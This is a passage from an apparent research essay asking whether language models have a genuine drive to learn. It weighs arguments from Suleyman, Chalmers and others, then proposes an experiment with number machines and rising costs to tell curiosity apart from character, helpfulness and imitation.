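The remaining possibility is a disposition to seek information in order to learn from it, which does not require the model to feel anything. A model with such a drive would look for information it could not use and give something up to get it. It would ignore noise and stop once it had learned what there was to learn.

A curiosity-like drive can be compatible with the other three accounts, because they concern where a behaviour came from. Post-training could create a character that really acts to learn, just as schooling can leave a person with a lasting interest in history. The other accounts conflict with a drive only if the character, the usefulness of the information or the wording of the prompt fully explains the model's choices.

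### The claim that models have no innate preferences

Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, rejects the idea that AI systems have drives in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026). He writes that they "do not have innate preferences or underlying motivations" and describes them as "internally hollow". He argues partly from biology. Living things have to keep themselves alive and stable, and he holds that preferences are generally understood to arise from this need, which language models lack.

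Another argument is that the evidence is circular. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution that encourages it to approach its own existence "with curiosity and openness". If Claude then expresses curiosity about itself, Suleyman argues, it is only reflecting what its developer put in.

The circularity argument is strong against interviews, because a model may simply repeat what it learned about itself. It is weaker against claims about behaviour. A model trained to choose informative tasks still has that disposition, just as a person can have a taste for crosswords that isn't innate. Anyone who relies on the model needs to know how it chooses tasks, even if training explains why.

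The biological argument also concerns more than behaviour, since the UCB1 algorithm seeks out uncertain options and has no body to keep alive. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, offers terms for more modest claims about behaviour, describing the models people talk to as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires". Borah and colleagues likewise use "model curiosity" for observable behaviour, without attributing a psychological state to the model.

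Gilg and colleagues found an internal pattern that predicts choices in two models and controls them in one. This makes "internally hollow" harder to defend if it means that nothing inside a model corresponds to its preferences. The researchers do not take the pattern as evidence of experience. Some theories treat representations of this sort as necessary, but not sufficient, for experiences that feel good or bad.

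In *Unconscious by default?* (2026), the cognitive neuroscientist Steve Fleming takes a similar middle position. He doubts sweeping claims that AI is conscious, as well as sweeping claims that it isn't, and argues for studying these systems with the methods of psychology. On that basis, researchers can test whether a model acts in order to learn.

### An experiment to separate the accounts

The experiment needs two tasks that match in reward, subject and length, only one of which would settle something the model can't predict. Simple number machines would do. The prompt explains that each machine either doubles or squares its input, that both rules are equally likely, and that a machine never changes its rule. It then shows two earlier runs of each machine:

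| Machine | Earlier runs | Result for an input of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 0 → 0, 5 → 10 | 6 |
| Open | 0 → 0, 2 → 4 | 6 or 9 |

The settled machine must be doubling, since squaring 5 would give 25, not 10. The open machine could be doing either, because both rules turn 0 into 0 and 2 into 4. The model chooses one machine, and the software runs it with an input of 3 and shows the result. The model then writes a 50-word log entry about the run. According to the prompt, both entries are worth the same and nobody will use either machine again.

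The machines have meaningless names, and the tester swaps their order and their roles between runs. In half the runs, the settled machine squares its input. Since the model sees the result before it writes, neither entry is harder to get right.

A third machine controls for surprise. It tosses a fair coin each time it runs to decide whether to double or square, and the tester explains this in the prompt. Its next result is as hard to predict as the open machine's, but seeing it does not improve any later prediction. In separate trials, the tester offers the model a choice between this machine and the settled one. A model that favours surprising results will choose the coin machine over the settled one as often as it chooses the open one, while a model that acts to learn will choose the open one more often.

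#### Checking that the model understands

If a model hasn't noticed that the open machine is uncertain, its choices aren't evidence for or against curiosity. The tester should therefore ask, in separate sessions, for the probability of each result. The model should be sure about the settled machine and divided between the possible results for the open one. After seeing a run with an input of 3, it should be able to predict whether the open machine will return 8 or 16 for an input of 4. A model that has seen only another run with 2 should still be unsure. These checks cover the first two requirements. To test retention, the tester can clear the prompt, keep the model's notes and ask again.

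#### Raising the cost

At first both tasks take the same amount of work. The tester then adds a dull chore to the open machine, such as copying out one word on 10, 20, 40 or 80 lines. The choices should roughly follow

P(open) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b − k × lines))

where b is the attraction of the open machine at equal cost and k is the model's aversion to each extra line. The model is indifferent when the number of lines equals b/k. With b = 1 and k = 0.05, for example, it picks the open machine 73% of the time at no extra cost, 50% at 20 lines and 27% at 40.

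The tester measures the same limit for the coin machine. If the model accepts 20 lines for the open machine but only 5 for the coin machine, it accepts about 15 of the 20 because there is something to learn. In other runs, the tester attaches the chore to the settled machine to check whether the model responds to the chore at all. With 400 choices at each level, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

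#### What each account predicts

The tester repeats the experiment with three changes to the prompt: a different character, a user who needs to know the open machine's rule, and wording that presents a machine as a mystery.

| Account | No use and no extra cost | Rising cost | What changes the choice most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned character | Prefers the open machine if the Assistant is a curious character | Pays what such a character would pay | A different character |
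| By-product of helpfulness | Picks each machine about half the time | Gives up the open machine at the first extra lines | A user who needs the rule |
| Imitation | Prefers whichever machine sounds more intriguing | Has no stable limit | The wording, even for the coin machine |
| Unfelt drive | Prefers the open machine | Pays up to a fairly stable limit | Whether anything is left to learn |

The row for a drive includes one more test, in which the tester reveals the open machine's rule in advance and keeps everything else about the task the same. The preference should then vanish.

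Some results would be ambiguous. Helpfulness training could create a habit of seeking useful information that carries over to information with no use. If the model then gave something up to get that information but not to get noise, the training would have produced a drive. Losing the preference under a different character is also hard to interpret if the prompt describes someone who doesn't care about answers, because the model may just be following an instruction. A better prompt would describe a tired clerk near the end of a shift and not mention curiosity. If the preference still disappeared, the drive would belong to the character and not to the model in general.

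If a model prefers the settled machine, that would suggest an aversion to uncertainty like the one Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 showed in the bandit with drifting averages. If it chooses each machine about half the time when neither takes extra work, that would be no evidence of a drive. But few people would copy out 20 lines to learn whether a machine doubles or squares numbers, so a tester should try more interesting puzzles before concluding that the model has no such drive.

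With an open-weight model, researchers could use the method of Gilg and colleagues to look for internal activity that predicts a choice of the open machine. Suppressing that activity would come close to the test Amayuelas and colleagues propose for acting in order to learn. Giving the pretrained version the same choices would show whether the preference existed before post-training.

Testing the fifth requirement needs a freer version of the task, because here the tester chose both the machines and the question. A first step would be to give the model several runs, let it choose the machine and input for each, and not ask it to write a log. Feeding 3 to the open machine would settle its rule, whereas feeding it another 2 would only repeat a result the model could already predict.
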